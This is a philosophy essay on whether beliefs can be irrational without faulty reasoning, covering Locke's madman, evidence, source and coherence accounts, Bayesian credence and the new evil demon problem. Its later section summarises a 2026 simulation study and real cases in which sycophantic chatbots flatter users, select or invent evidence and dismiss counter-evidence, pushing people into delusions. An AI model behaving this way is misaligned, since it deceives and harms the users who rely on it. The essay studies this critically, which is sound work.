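# Irrational belief without bad reasoning, and blame for acting on it

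## What it means to call a belief irrational

To call a belief irrational is to criticize how someone holds it, not just to say that it is false. Philosophers disagree about what the fault is. The usual candidates are bad reasoning, a poor fit with the evidence, a bad cause, and a clash with the person's other beliefs. In most everyday cases these occur together, so it hardly matters which of them makes the belief irrational. They can occur separately when someone is certain of something false without having reasoned badly, because they were deceived or because a drug, a brain injury or another person's interference caused the conviction. When such people act on their beliefs, sometimes with terrible results, it matters a great deal whether anyone can fairly blame them.

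### Locke's madman

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, published in 1689, the English philosopher John Locke describes a man who believes he is a king and therefore demands attendance, respect and obedience. Others think they are made of glass, so they move as carefully as a brittle body would require. Locke found nothing wrong with these inferences. The first man reasons that he is a king, that people owe a king obedience, and that these people therefore owe him obedience. If the premises were true, the conclusion would be too. Locke thought that madmen join some ideas together wrongly, mistake the result for truth, and then "argue right from wrong principles", meaning wrong starting points.

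Locke contrasted madmen with "idiots", the word of his time for people with severe intellectual disabilities. He thought the faculties themselves were impaired in idiots. They take ideas in dully or retain them badly, and cannot easily compare or abstract, so they form very few propositions and "reason scarce at all". The madman forms plenty of propositions and reasons well from them, but one of them is badly wrong. Locke thought that a man of sound understanding in everything else might on one particular point be as frantic as any inmate of Bedlam, the London asylum.

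*John Locke's Account of Madness* (Tabb, 2023) traces this view to notebooks that Locke kept while travelling in France in the mid-1670s. Locke was asking at what stage a mad person's thinking goes wrong. He ruled out the first intake of simple ideas and the drawing of conclusions, which left the proposition, the point where a person takes an idea to match something real. This answer was unusual because it placed the disorder in the contents of thought. Physicians such as Thomas Willis, whose theories Locke had studied at Oxford, explained madness by disturbances in the "animal spirits", the fine substances that supposedly carried sensation and movement. The idea that a person can be severely ill and still reason well also has modern defenders. *Rationality in Mental Disorders* (Cardella, 2020) argues from patients' test results and reasoning styles that schizophrenia and delusional disorder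 can be deficits in social cognition or common sense without being deficits in rationality.

Locke returned to madness in the 1700 edition of the *Essay*, and what he added makes the madman look less innocent. The edition had two new chapters, and Boespflug and Pasnau point out in *Locke on Enthusiasm* that in both he tries to explain how people go so badly wrong about the world. One is about the association of ideas. Locke wrote that some ideas belong together by nature, but that chance and custom can join unrelated ones. If a maid tells a child about goblins in the dark, he may never again be able to think of darkness without them, even as a grown man. While such a bond lasts, argument cannot loosen it, though time sometimes does. Locke was willing to call this "opposition to reason" madness, said that almost everyone has a touch of it, and traced it to the same root as the madness of the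 man who thinks he is a king. So the madman of the later chapter reasons well from his conviction, but arguments against it cannot change his mind.

### Is bad reasoning the only fault?

One natural view is that a belief is irrational only if faulty reasoning produced it or sustains it. This report uses its own label for that view, the reasoning-failure account. The closest published view is the "Standard Picture", which Sullivan-Bissett discusses in *Irrationality* (2025) and on which being rational means reasoning by principles based on logic, probability theory and the like.

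How much this covers depends on what counts as a faulty step. In a narrow form, only inferential error counts, that is, a mistake in passing from some beliefs or experiences to a further belief. Psychologists have collected many examples. Sullivan-Bissett cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which 85 per cent of participants judged it more probable that a woman called Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In another, the Wason selection task, participants have to decide which of four double-sided cards they must turn over to find out whether a rule of the form "if a then b" is true, and more than 90 per cent choose wrongly. (They do far better when the rule concerns something familiar. With a rule about the legal drinking age, 75 per cent of a group of college students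 got it right.)

In a broad sense, ignoring evidence is a failure of reasoning too. Sullivan-Bissett also gives an example of this. Katie believes her wife is faithful because of the occasional expression of love, and disregards the late evenings, the phone calls in the middle of the night and the loss of interest in their intimate life. Perhaps none of Katie's individual inferences is a glaring mistake, but she has ignored many defeaters, the philosophers' term for information that removes or weakens the support for a belief.

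On the narrow form, the madman's belief that he is a king is not irrational, because he did not infer it from anything and what he infers from it follows. In Locke's telling, the man takes a fancy for a reality directly, much as other people take what they see for real without reasoning their way to it, and in the notebooks the error comes before any syllogism. The objection that he makes a terrible hidden inference from "I vividly imagine being a king" to "I am a king" therefore doesn't fit Locke's description.

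On the broad form he may well be irrational, depending on facts that the original passage leaves out. Nobody bows to him, and his family call him by his old name. If he has noticed this and still holds the belief, he is in Katie's position, and Locke in 1700 seems to think that he is. If he has an explanation for each fact (the courtiers are in hiding, the family are in the pay of a usurper), then whether he is irrational depends on whether those explanations are any good.

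"Not irrational" is also weaker than "rational". Sullivan-Bissett points out that some mental activity is neither rational nor irrational. For instance, the standards of rationality don't apply to daydreaming that one is the world Rubik's Cube champion. A defender of the narrow form could say the same of the madman's founding conviction. This is a little hard to accept, because a belief, unlike a daydream, is supposed to match the world.

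### Evidence, source and coherence

Locke also gives a classic statement of a different view. In the other chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1700, on religious "enthusiasm", he says that the one sure mark of a lover of truth is not to hold any proposition with "greater assurance than the proofs it is built upon will warrant". This is close to the evidence account, on which a belief is irrational if the person holds it more firmly than their evidence supports, however the belief arose. Locke was criticizing people who felt certain that God had spoken to them and offered the feeling as proof. He complained that they "are sure, because they are sure": they take the message for a revelation because they firmly believe it, and believe it because it is a revelation. Zealots with opposing beliefs feel equally certain, so the strength of a conviction can't be evidence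 that it is true.

On the evidence account, the madman is irrational because he believes he is a king far more firmly than anything he has seen or heard supports. His good logic doesn't make the beliefs he infers from this one reasonable either, such as the belief that the people around him owe him obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) reports that, on most views, nobody can make an unsupported belief reasonable by adopting other unsupported beliefs that entail it. The philosopher John Broome argued for this by pointing out that every proposition entails itself, so if entailment were enough, any belief could make itself reasonable.

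On the source account, a belief's cause can by itself make it irrational. The madman is then irrational if a violent imagination, or an accidental joining of ideas, is the wrong sort of cause. Locke's contrast between natural connections and those due to chance suggests something like this view. A related idea appears in work on clinical delusions, such as the conviction, after brain damage, that an impostor has replaced one's wife. Bayne, in *Delusion and the Norms of Rationality*, argues that a belief is a delusion because the systems that fix belief have failed to work as designed, and that this account is better than one based on departures from the norms of rationality. But Bayne is explaining what a delusion is, not what makes a belief irrational, so someone could accept the whole proposal and still deny that a malfunction is enough for irrationality.

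The difficulty for the source account is that people are often unaware of the causes acting on them. Locke gives the example of a grown man who once made himself sick on honey, and who now feels queasy at the very word and knows why. If this had happened in early childhood, he would feel the same queasiness but attribute it to his nature. Beliefs can also have forgotten causes, and it is not obvious that a cause the believer cannot detect should count against a belief's rationality.

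One side of that dispute is internalism, the view that the rationality of a belief depends only on what is available from the believer's own perspective. The other is externalism, the view that it also depends on facts outside that perspective, such as how reliable the belief's source is. The source account is externalist if hidden causes count. The evidence account is internalist if a person's evidence consists only of their experiences and memories, and externalist if it also includes facts about the world around them. There is some disagreement about what "available" means. Wedgwood, in *Internalism Re-explained*, defends a version of internalism on which only facts about what is present in the thinker's mind matter, and denies that thinkers must be able to discover all of these facts by reflection alone.

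The last of the four is the coherence account, on which a belief is irrational only if it clashes with the believer's other attitudes. The madman's beliefs are coherent, so on this account he is not irrational. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, describe two brothers, Tom and Tim, who each believe that they are Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom has tried to fly several times without success, and believes that he can't. Tim believes that he can. Tim responds worse to the evidence, since he is wrong about being Superman and about being able to fly, while Tom is wrong only about being Superman. But only Tom contradicts himself. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality. One is responding to evidence and other reasons, and the other is coherence. Locke's king is like Tim, coherent but unresponsive to the evidence.

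Some philosophers, including Broome and T. M. Scanlon, have held that rationality is just coherence. One argument for this view uses an example of Broome's. Lois has a piece of fish that contains salmonella, which is an excellent reason not to eat it. She has no idea that it does, and nobody would call her irrational for eating it. The argument is that rationality, unlike reasons, therefore depends on the state of a person's mind. The standard reply is that rationality requires people to respond to the reasons their evidence gives them, and nothing in Lois's evidence suggests salmonella. That reply seems right as far as it goes, and most epistemologists reject the coherence account as a theory of rational belief. The dispute may be partly about words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because Broome and Scanlon do not deny that evidence matters but want to reserve the word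 "rationality" for coherence.

The coherence account and the narrow reasoning-failure account are different views, though they are easy to confuse because the madman does not count as irrational on either. Suppose someone reasons that every member of the club pays by card, and that the stranger at the bar paid by card, so the stranger must be a member. The inference is bad, but the three beliefs are consistent.

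### False, unsupported, irrational, blameworthy

Much confusion about these cases comes from failing to distinguish four criticisms of a belief. A belief can be false with nothing else wrong with it. For example, a commuter reads on the station board that the 8.15 is running, but the company cancels the train while she walks to the platform.

A belief can also be unsupported but true. A man feels sure, on a hunch, that it will rain on Saturday. He hasn't looked at a forecast, but it does rain. The four accounts differ on whether his belief is irrational. It is irrational on the evidence account, but on the coherence account it is irrational only if it conflicts with something else he believes.

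Almost anyone would call a driver's belief that she will be on time irrational if she also believes that the trip takes an hour and that she has forty minutes, knows of no short cut, and doesn't expect to be lucky. Her beliefs conflict, her evidence suggests that she will be late, and she has failed to draw that very easy conclusion.

A belief is blameworthy when the person is at fault for having it. For example, someone might reverse out of a drive believing the path behind the car is clear because he didn't bother to look. He is to blame for not looking, and philosophers call this sort of error culpable ignorance.

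Wedgwood objects to defining a rational belief as one that the believer cannot be blamed for, as some philosophers have tried to do, because a person can be blameless in two ways. Someone who kills in self-defence may have a justification, which implies that the act was in some way right, while someone who kills because they have gone insane may have an excuse, which removes the blame without showing that the act was right. Rational belief is like the justified act. So even if everyone agrees that Locke's madman can't help his conviction, and that it would be cruel to hold it against him, that doesn't show the conviction is rational.

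### The belief, the act and the agent

When someone acts on a mistaken belief, we can ask whether the belief is irrational, whether the act is irrational, and whether the person is to blame. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Fogal and Worsnip develop an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams that helps to separate the questions. Someone who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink from a glass of petrol. In one version, the petrol looks and smells like gin and tonic, and a barman served it when the person ordered one. In the other, it looks and smells like petrol and is sitting in a mechanic's garage, but the person still believes it is gin and tonic. In both versions, the fact that the glass contains petrol counts against drinking from it. But in the bar, neither the belief nor the drinking is irrational, because the customer had no way of knowing.

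In the garage case, the belief is irrational given the evidence. Drinking fits the person's desires and beliefs perfectly, and refusing the glass would be incoherent. Fogal and Worsnip nonetheless hold that drinking would be irrational in a clear and ordinary sense. The verdict on the act therefore depends on whether one judges it against the person's beliefs or their evidence. The same issue arises with the man who believes he is made of glass and wraps himself up carefully, since it would be foolish not to, given what he believes.

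Calling a belief irrational does not settle whether the person is to blame for acting on it. Suppose the person in the garage hands the glass to a friend, who drinks it and falls ill. If he was careless, the friend has a grievance. If he had lost the capacity to tell petrol from gin, through no fault of his own, he has at least a partial excuse, even though his belief fits his evidence just as badly.

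### Degrees of confidence

So far belief has been treated as all or nothing, but people can be more or less sure of a claim, and Locke's maxim was about how much assurance to give it. The modern term is credence, a person's degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty. Credences can also be incoherent, as when someone has a credence of 0.61 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't, which add up to more than 1.

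The credence held before a given piece of evidence arrives is the prior. Bayes' rule gives the credence that a person should have afterwards, and it is simplest with odds. The odds on a claim are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone wakes up with a credence of 0.2 that it rained in the night, and sees that the pavement is wet. The chance of a wet pavement is 0.9 if it rained and 0.3 if it didn't, since the street cleaners sometimes come by, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43.

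Suppose the madman starts with a credence of 0.999999 that he is a king, or odds of about a million to one. Each day he sees a new, independent sign that he isn't, which is a thousand times more probable if he is a commoner than if he is a king, so the likelihood ratio is 1/1000. After two days his odds should be about even. After the third they should be about 1 to 1000, and he should have given up the belief.

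If he starts with a credence of exactly 1 that he is a king, none of this happens. His odds are 1 to 0, and however many times he multiplies them by 1/1000, the probability that he is not a king stays at 0. Bayes' rule gives no answer if he sees evidence that would be impossible if he were a king. Otherwise, he can apply the rule correctly to every sign he sees and remain certain until he dies.

This is awkward for the broad form of the reasoning-failure account. The man has not ignored his evidence in any obvious sense, because he gave each item the weight that the rule assigns to it, which was zero. To call him irrational, a defender of the broad form has to fault his initial certainty. But Bayes' rule determines only how to revise a prior, not which prior to start from, and criticizing his starting point looks much more like applying the evidence account than criticizing his reasoning.

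## A careful reasoner given misleading evidence: the demon's victim and the chatbot user

Locke's madman starts from a wild conviction, which a critic can at least object to. Other people start from ordinary assumptions and reason in ordinary ways, but become certain of something false because someone has tampered with what they see and hear. Philosophers have argued about an extreme case of this since the early 1980s, and in 2026 a group of cognitive scientists simulated a much milder one, in which a chatbot flatters its user.

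### Norma and Vicki

In 1641 René Descartes imagined a demon powerful enough to deceive him about everything around him, and asked how he could know that there was no such demon. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) supposed that a demon or a malevolent scientist really had made our perception, memory and inference unreliable without our noticing, and asked whether our beliefs would be any less justified. They thought not, because our experiences and reasoning would be the same as without the demon. Cohen (1984) developed the argument in *Justification and truth*, and philosophers now call it the new evil demon problem.

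Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* describes two characters, Norma and Vicki. Norma is walking around a park and forming true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, her psychological duplicate, is floating in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer feeds her the same experiences. If Norma believes that there is a bench ahead, so does Vicki, for what seems to her the same reason. But there is no bench ahead of Vicki, and she has no way to find that out.

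The target was reliabilism, an externalist theory that Alvin Goldman had put forward in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The theory explains well why it is reasonable to trust one's eyes and unreasonable to trust a whim. It also has an answer to Descartes, since the mere possibility of a demon doesn't make anyone's eyesight unreliable. But in Vicki's world, perception is wholly unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument that deceived people are no less justified in their beliefs than we are, even though wholly unreliable processes produce those beliefs, so reliability can't be necessary for justification.

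Most epistemologists who have discussed the case accept the premise that Vicki is as justified as Norma. Cohen's reason was that justification is normative, and that someone whose belief suits the available evidence is not responsible for "circumstances beyond his ken". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anyone who calls the victim irrational ought to be able to say where her reasoning goes wrong, a challenge that bears directly on the reasoning-failure account. Finding such an error seems hard, because Norma takes every step that Vicki takes.

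Lehrer and Cohen were a little more cautious. They granted that there is some reason to say deceived people are less well justified than they think, and they explained why with a distinction of Lehrer's. Personal justification depends on how well a belief fits with everything else the person accepts, including what they accept about their own reliability. Verific justification depends on how well it would fit with what was left if all the person's errors were removed. Vicki's belief in the bench has personal justification but no verific justification, because it rests on her false assumption that nobody is deceiving her.

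Goldman spent decades looking for a reply. In 1986 he suggested that a process has to be reliable only in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that match our general beliefs about the actual one. He dropped this two years later, partly because it was unclear which beliefs counted, or whose. He then distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which a person has if they blamelessly hold a belief that an unreliable process produced. Laurence BonJour objected that Vicki is intuitively at least as justified as Norma, and a lesser kind of justification doesn't capture that. Other reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. But Graham reports that even they usually grant that she is rational to hold them, so there is more agreement about whether her beliefs are irrational than one would expect from the size of the literature.

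### Justified, or only excused?

The most serious dissent comes from philosophers who start from knowledge. Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, argues that a person's evidence is exactly what they know. Suppose one woman sees that there is blood on a knife, while a demon gives another woman an experience she could not tell apart from the first woman's. The first woman's evidence includes the fact that there is blood on the knife. The second woman doesn't know any such fact, because there isn't one, so her evidence is different and does not support her belief.

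Thomas Kelly objected that the second woman's belief is surely more reasonable than one adopted on a whim. Williamson agrees that there is something good about it, but he attributes this to her dispositions. She is using the same visual abilities that give people knowledge every day, but in unlucky circumstances. He thinks that we approve of her dispositions and carry that approval over to the belief.

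In *Rationality and Truth*, Cohen and Comesaña describe the three norms behind this reply. They assume for the sake of argument that the primary norm is that people should believe what their evidence sufficiently supports. A secondary norm requires a general disposition to comply with the primary one, and a tertiary norm requires people to do what someone with that disposition would do in their situation. On Williamson's view, the demon's victim complies with the secondary and tertiary norms but violates the primary one, which determines whether a belief is justified. Her belief is therefore unjustified, but she has an excuse.

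Cohen and Comesaña then use one of Williamson's own examples against him. A "brain scrambler" makes a woman reason fallaciously to a conclusion that goes strongly against her evidence, such as that one job candidate is more deserving than another. Williamson holds that she too complies with the secondary and tertiary norms, and that this is just another sceptical scenario with the interference at a slightly different point. Cohen and Comesaña are not inclined to call her rational, which seems right. The demon gives Vicki false material to reason from but leaves her reasoning intact, whereas the scrambler damages the reasoning itself. If the same excuse applies to both women, it can't explain why Vicki seems rational.

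Littlejohn's version of the reply, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, handles this better. He distinguishes excuses from exemptions. People are exempt from blame if they lack the rational capacities needed to answer for what they do, or if something has compromised those capacities, which presumably covers the scrambled woman. People need an excuse when their capacities are intact but they lacked sufficient reason for what they did or believed. He argues that they deserve one only if they used those capacities well. So saying that Vicki was perfectly reasonable is a way of excusing her, and it does not show that her belief was justified.

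Littlejohn adds that good reasoning can't guarantee that people do what they ought to do. Someone might pump poisoned water to a household without any way of knowing about the poison. However carefully they thought, they ought not to have pumped the water. He concludes that being rational and being justified are different, for beliefs as well as acts.

This is convincing about the water, where people could be harmed, but it is less clear what Vicki has done that she ought not to have done. Littlejohn needs a norm that she violates by believing in a bench that isn't there, and Cohen and Comesaña doubt that a belief violates a norm just by being false. A false belief is certainly incorrect, but so is a pianist's performance of a Mozart sonata when she changes some notes for artistic effect, and it doesn't follow that she ought not to play it that way. Cohen and Comesaña also reject the distinction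 between rational and justified belief, because they think a rational belief just is a rationally justified one, much as a moral act is a morally justified one. Ballarini, in *Epistemic Blame and the New Evil Demon Problem*, makes a complementary objection. The excuse reply seems plausible because of the familiar difference between morally justified and morally blameless acts. Ballarini considers three ways of drawing that difference and argues that, on each of them, it is hard to see how a parallel distinction for beliefs would explain away the intuition about Vicki.

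In *A Plea for Falsehoods*, Comesaña argues that false beliefs can be rational because actions based on them can be. You want to meet a friend, who has told you that he will be at the movies if it rains and in the park otherwise. The forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain, so you go to the movies. In one version it stays dry and you miss him, and everyone agrees that going was still rational. In another version it does rain, but your friend unpredictably goes to the park anyway. Going to the movies seems just as rational here, although you went because you falsely believed he would be there. If that belief had been irrational, going would have been irrational too, so the belief was rational despite being false.

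Comesaña argues that rational action depends on beliefs as well as credences, because the two play different roles. You weigh your 0.9 credence in rain against how much you want to see your friend. Your belief about his plan determines which possibilities you weigh, and those don't include his being in the park in the rain.

A philosopher who thinks that only knowledge is rational has to say that the second trip was irrational, though excusable. That seems wrong, because it is hard to see why the trip would need an excuse. The view also makes many everyday beliefs irrational. As Cohen and Comesaña point out, if your child takes your car keys while you are in the shower, your belief about where the keys are becomes irrational even though nothing in your head has changed. Littlejohn's more moderate position avoids this, since he accepts that such beliefs can be rational and denies only that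 they are justified.

### When the victim acts

Whether a deceived person is justified or merely excused matters most when someone else gets hurt. Suppose a hoaxer stages a street attack so convincingly that a passer-by knocks the supposed attacker down. Nobody should blame her. But Littlejohn, following several legal theorists, holds that force against an apparent aggressor is justified only if he is an aggressor, and that otherwise it is at most excused.

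The usual argument that the passer-by is excused rather than justified is about what other people may do. If her blow is justified, it seems that the actor ought not to fight back and that a bystander who knows about the hoax ought not to stop her. Both conclusions seem wrong. If she is merely excused, the actor may defend himself and the bystander may step in. She may also owe the actor amends, just as Littlejohn suggests that someone who unknowingly poisoned others might. He cites experiments by John Darley and Paul Robinson in which ordinary people's judgements about justification depended on the actual situation, not just on what motivated the agent.

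These points all concern the act of hitting the man. We can consistently say that the passer-by's belief was rational and justified, and that hitting him was the rational thing to do, but that she should not have done it and has an excuse. Cohen seems to have room for this combination, since Littlejohn reports that Cohen does not think norms of action depend on the agent's evidence in the way that norms of belief do.

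In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, Williamson argues that if how things seem to people is enough to justify their beliefs, then bigots are justified in their nastiest moral convictions, which seem obviously true to them, and it becomes difficult to deny that they are justified in acting on those convictions. This is a problem for internalists who let any strong impression count as support. It is less of a problem for someone who defends Vicki on the grounds that she has overlooked nothing, since most bigots have overlooked a great deal.

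### An ideal reasoner and a flattering chatbot

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using an AI chatbot for office tasks. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite this case and the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 others. The suspected cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users and validate what they say. Chatbots acquire it in training because people give higher ratings to answers they find agreeable. Chandra and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could mislead even someone who makes no mistakes in reasoning.

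They simulated a user who is unsure about a single fact, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, and the user starts with a credence of 0.5. Each conversation lasts 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her credences. If her credence that vaccines are dangerous is 0.7, she says that they are dangerous 70 per cent of the time.
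2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one of the two.
4. The user revises her credence by Bayes' rule.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she just voiced, inventing something if necessary. It does not aim to convince her of either view. The simulated chatbot is sycophantic with probability π in each round and impartial otherwise. For real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 70 per cent. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood.

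The first simulated user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. For her, each report that vaccines are dangerous has a likelihood ratio of 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5, in favour of danger, and each report that they are safe counts equally against it. She starts at even odds and reaches the required 99 to 1 once the misleading reports outnumber the accurate ones by twelve (1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130). If the chatbot really is impartial, the chance of this happening is (2/3) to the power of 12, or about 0.8 per cent, even if the conversation goes on forever.

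With sycophancy, the rate of catastrophic spirals was already significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1, and it rose to 50 per cent at π = 1. At that point the user hears only flattery, so she becomes certain of one view or the other, and half the time it is the false one. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π above 0. So the harm comes partly from the false claims and partly from the loop in which the user's opinion influences the evidence, which then strengthens the opinion.

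Calling this user an ideal reasoner is a bit generous. Her arithmetic is perfect, but her credence that the chatbot flatters her is exactly 0, so no amount of agreement can make her suspect it. She resembles the madman who starts with a credence of 1 that he is a king. Someone who had never heard of sycophancy might reasonably overlook it for a while, but after a hundred compliments they ought to suspect that the chatbot is flattering them.

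### Truthful chatbots and wary users

Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. One restricted the chatbot to reporting true evidence, though it could still choose the more flattering of its two pieces. This reduced the number of spirals, but the rate still increased with π and was again significantly above the baseline when π was 0.1.

Suppose a chatbot is always sycophantic but never lies. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence suggests danger, which happens 64 per cent of the time. If she says that they are safe, it reports evidence of danger only when both pieces suggest danger, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The more strongly she believes that vaccines are dangerous, the more often she says so, and the more evidence of danger she hears. Once her credence that they are dangerous passes about 0.71,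 more than half of the true facts she hears wrongly suggest that they are.

The other remedy was to warn the user. The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. She begins by treating every value of π as equally likely, then uses the conversation to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is and whether vaccines are safe. On average this works well. If the chatbot flatters her constantly, she notices and stops trusting it, and her belief that vaccines are safe stays close to 0.5. If it flatters her only a little, she usually learns the truth. Spirals were much rarer than for the naive user. They were still significantly more common than the baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, and became less common from 0.6 upwards, where the flattery was easy to detect.

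When an informed user talked to a truthful sycophant, the rate was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful chatbot misled her more often than the ones that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect in a selection of true facts. They compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

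However, there is a limit to how often an informed user can be misled. Her picture of the chatbot is correct, so when she is 99 per cent sure of something, she is right at least 99 times in 100. Since she also starts from even odds, she can become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the values of π that she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are small, and reply that a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. That is a fair point about public health, but the high rates occur when the user is wrong about the chatbot. The result for reasoners who are ideal in every respect is much more modest than the paper's title suggests.

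The simulation is also limited in that it has no human participants, considers only one question, and uses independent pieces of evidence whose strength everyone knows. Chandra and colleagues report that different settings change the overall rates but not the pattern. Still, the starting credence of 0.5 seems important. If the user initially thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the universe was fake, the misleading reports would have to outnumber the accurate ones by 46 instead of 12, and she would almost never voice the idea for the chatbot to affirm. The model explains how an open question can become a certainty, but not how something so outlandish became an open question for Torres.

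Real chatbots do more than select evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) classifies 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages in the conversations it examines as ascribing grand significance to the user, for example by telling someone that their idea could be worth billions. In 3.6 per cent, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user. Chatbots also sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. Some of this might work on vanity or hope, in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't describe. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, carried on even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

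Chandra and colleagues conclude that we should not think of spiralling as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking. A safer conclusion is that it need not be one. A good reasoner could end up where Torres did, but that doesn't show that Torres reasoned well.

### Polluted environments

The philosopher Neil Levy makes a similar claim about public opinion in *Bad Beliefs* (2021), arguing that people who reject the scientific consensus on climate change or vaccines are often responding reasonably to the evidence they have. Hardly anyone can check the science for themselves, so people rely on signs of who is competent and honest, and on what others in their community believe. Levy regards these signs as genuine evidence about who is likely to be right. But companies and campaigners pollute the information environment by imitating the marks of expertise, with journals and institutes that look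 like real ones, and a person who responds sensibly to those marks can end up badly wrong. Levy therefore puts more hope in cleaning up that environment than in teaching people to think better.

Dan Williams, a philosopher who replied to the book in 2023, thinks this underestimates how often people want to believe things that suit their interests or show loyalty to their group, and look for sources that will help them do it. If so, they are partly responsible for the pollution, and more like Katie, who ignores the signs of her wife's affair, than like Vicki. Surely both kinds of person exist. One way to tell them apart would be to see whether they trust an impressive-looking institute just as readily when it contradicts their own side.

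### The four accounts

Vicki's case best supports the reasoning-failure account. She is not irrational on either form of the account, because she makes no bad inference and ignores no evidence. The account also doesn't count the informed chatbot user who has bad luck as irrational. The naive user is a harder case. She is not irrational on the narrow form, but she may be on the broad form, because she never treats the chatbot's repeated agreement with her as a reason to doubt it.

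Whether the evidence account counts Vicki as rational depends on what counts as evidence. If experiences count, she believes what her evidence supports and is rational. If Williamson is right that only knowledge counts, she may have almost no support for her belief in the bench. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) recommends accepting that radically different things can be evidence. Norma's evidence could then include facts about the park, while Vicki's consists of experiences. Even on Williamson's view, the user of a truthful sycophant may have better support for their belief than Vicki has for hers. Williamson grants that true evidence can make a falsehood highly probable, as when someone skilfully frames an innocent woman and the fingerprints and witnesses all point to her.

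On the coherence account, Vicki is not irrational, because her beliefs fit together as well as Norma's do. Most people want that verdict, but the account's standard is too weak. Locke's madman also meets it, and so would a chatbot user who ignored the evidence entirely, as long as her beliefs were consistent.

Vicki is the hardest case for the source account. A demon bent on deception is about as bad a cause as a belief could have, so if a bad cause were enough to make a belief irrational, hers would be. A defender could reply that the demon works through her senses and reasoning, and that a cause makes a belief irrational only if it bypasses these, as a device that plants a conviction without any evidence would. But then irrationality depends on how the cause produces the belief rather than on how bad the cause is.

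## A conviction planted in the mind with no evidence

Vicki has plenty of evidence that there is a bench ahead, because the demon gives her the experience of seeing one, and she forms her belief on that basis. Suppose the demon had instead made her certain of the bench without giving her that experience. She would then believe it without evidence, but she would not have reasoned badly, because she would not have inferred it from anything. Philosophers considered believers like this between 1980 and the early 1990s, while arguing about reliabilism.

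### Norman, Truetemp and the brain lesion

Laurence BonJour introduced a man called Norman in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his power makes him believe that the President is in New York City, without giving him a vision or anything else besides the belief.

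BonJour was attacking one answer to the regress problem. If every belief needs support from another belief, it is hard to see where the support could come from. Foundationalists reply that some beliefs are justified without support from others. Externalist foundationalists add that a reliable connection with the facts can be enough to justify these beliefs, even if the believer knows nothing about the connection. Norman's belief has that connection, but BonJour thought it was plainly unjustified.

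A supplement to lectures on BonJour's work describes a companion case about Samantha. She too comes to believe, correctly and through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York, but she has evidence that he is somewhere else. Samantha is irrational on the broad form of the reasoning-failure account because she has ignored a defeater, whereas Norman has ignored nothing obvious. BonJour objected that people like Norman are irresponsible to accept a belief with no reason to think its source reliable. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that BonJour's arguments rely on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. "Irresponsible" seems the wrong word when the belief first arrives, since Norman hasn't done anything. It fits better if he goes on trusting the belief after he has had a chance to wonder about it.

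In Keith Lehrer's 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge*, Mr Truetemp has brain surgery, and the surgeon implants a tiny device without telling him. The device measures the temperature and makes him think, correctly, that it is, say, 104 degrees. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer took it to be obvious that Truetemp doesn't know it is 104 degrees. The difficulty is that he has accurate information but no idea that it is accurate. *Externalism and the Truth Connection* (Mattey 2002) explains that Lehrer's chapter criticizes a wide range of externalist theories, partly for difficulties he thought they all shared.

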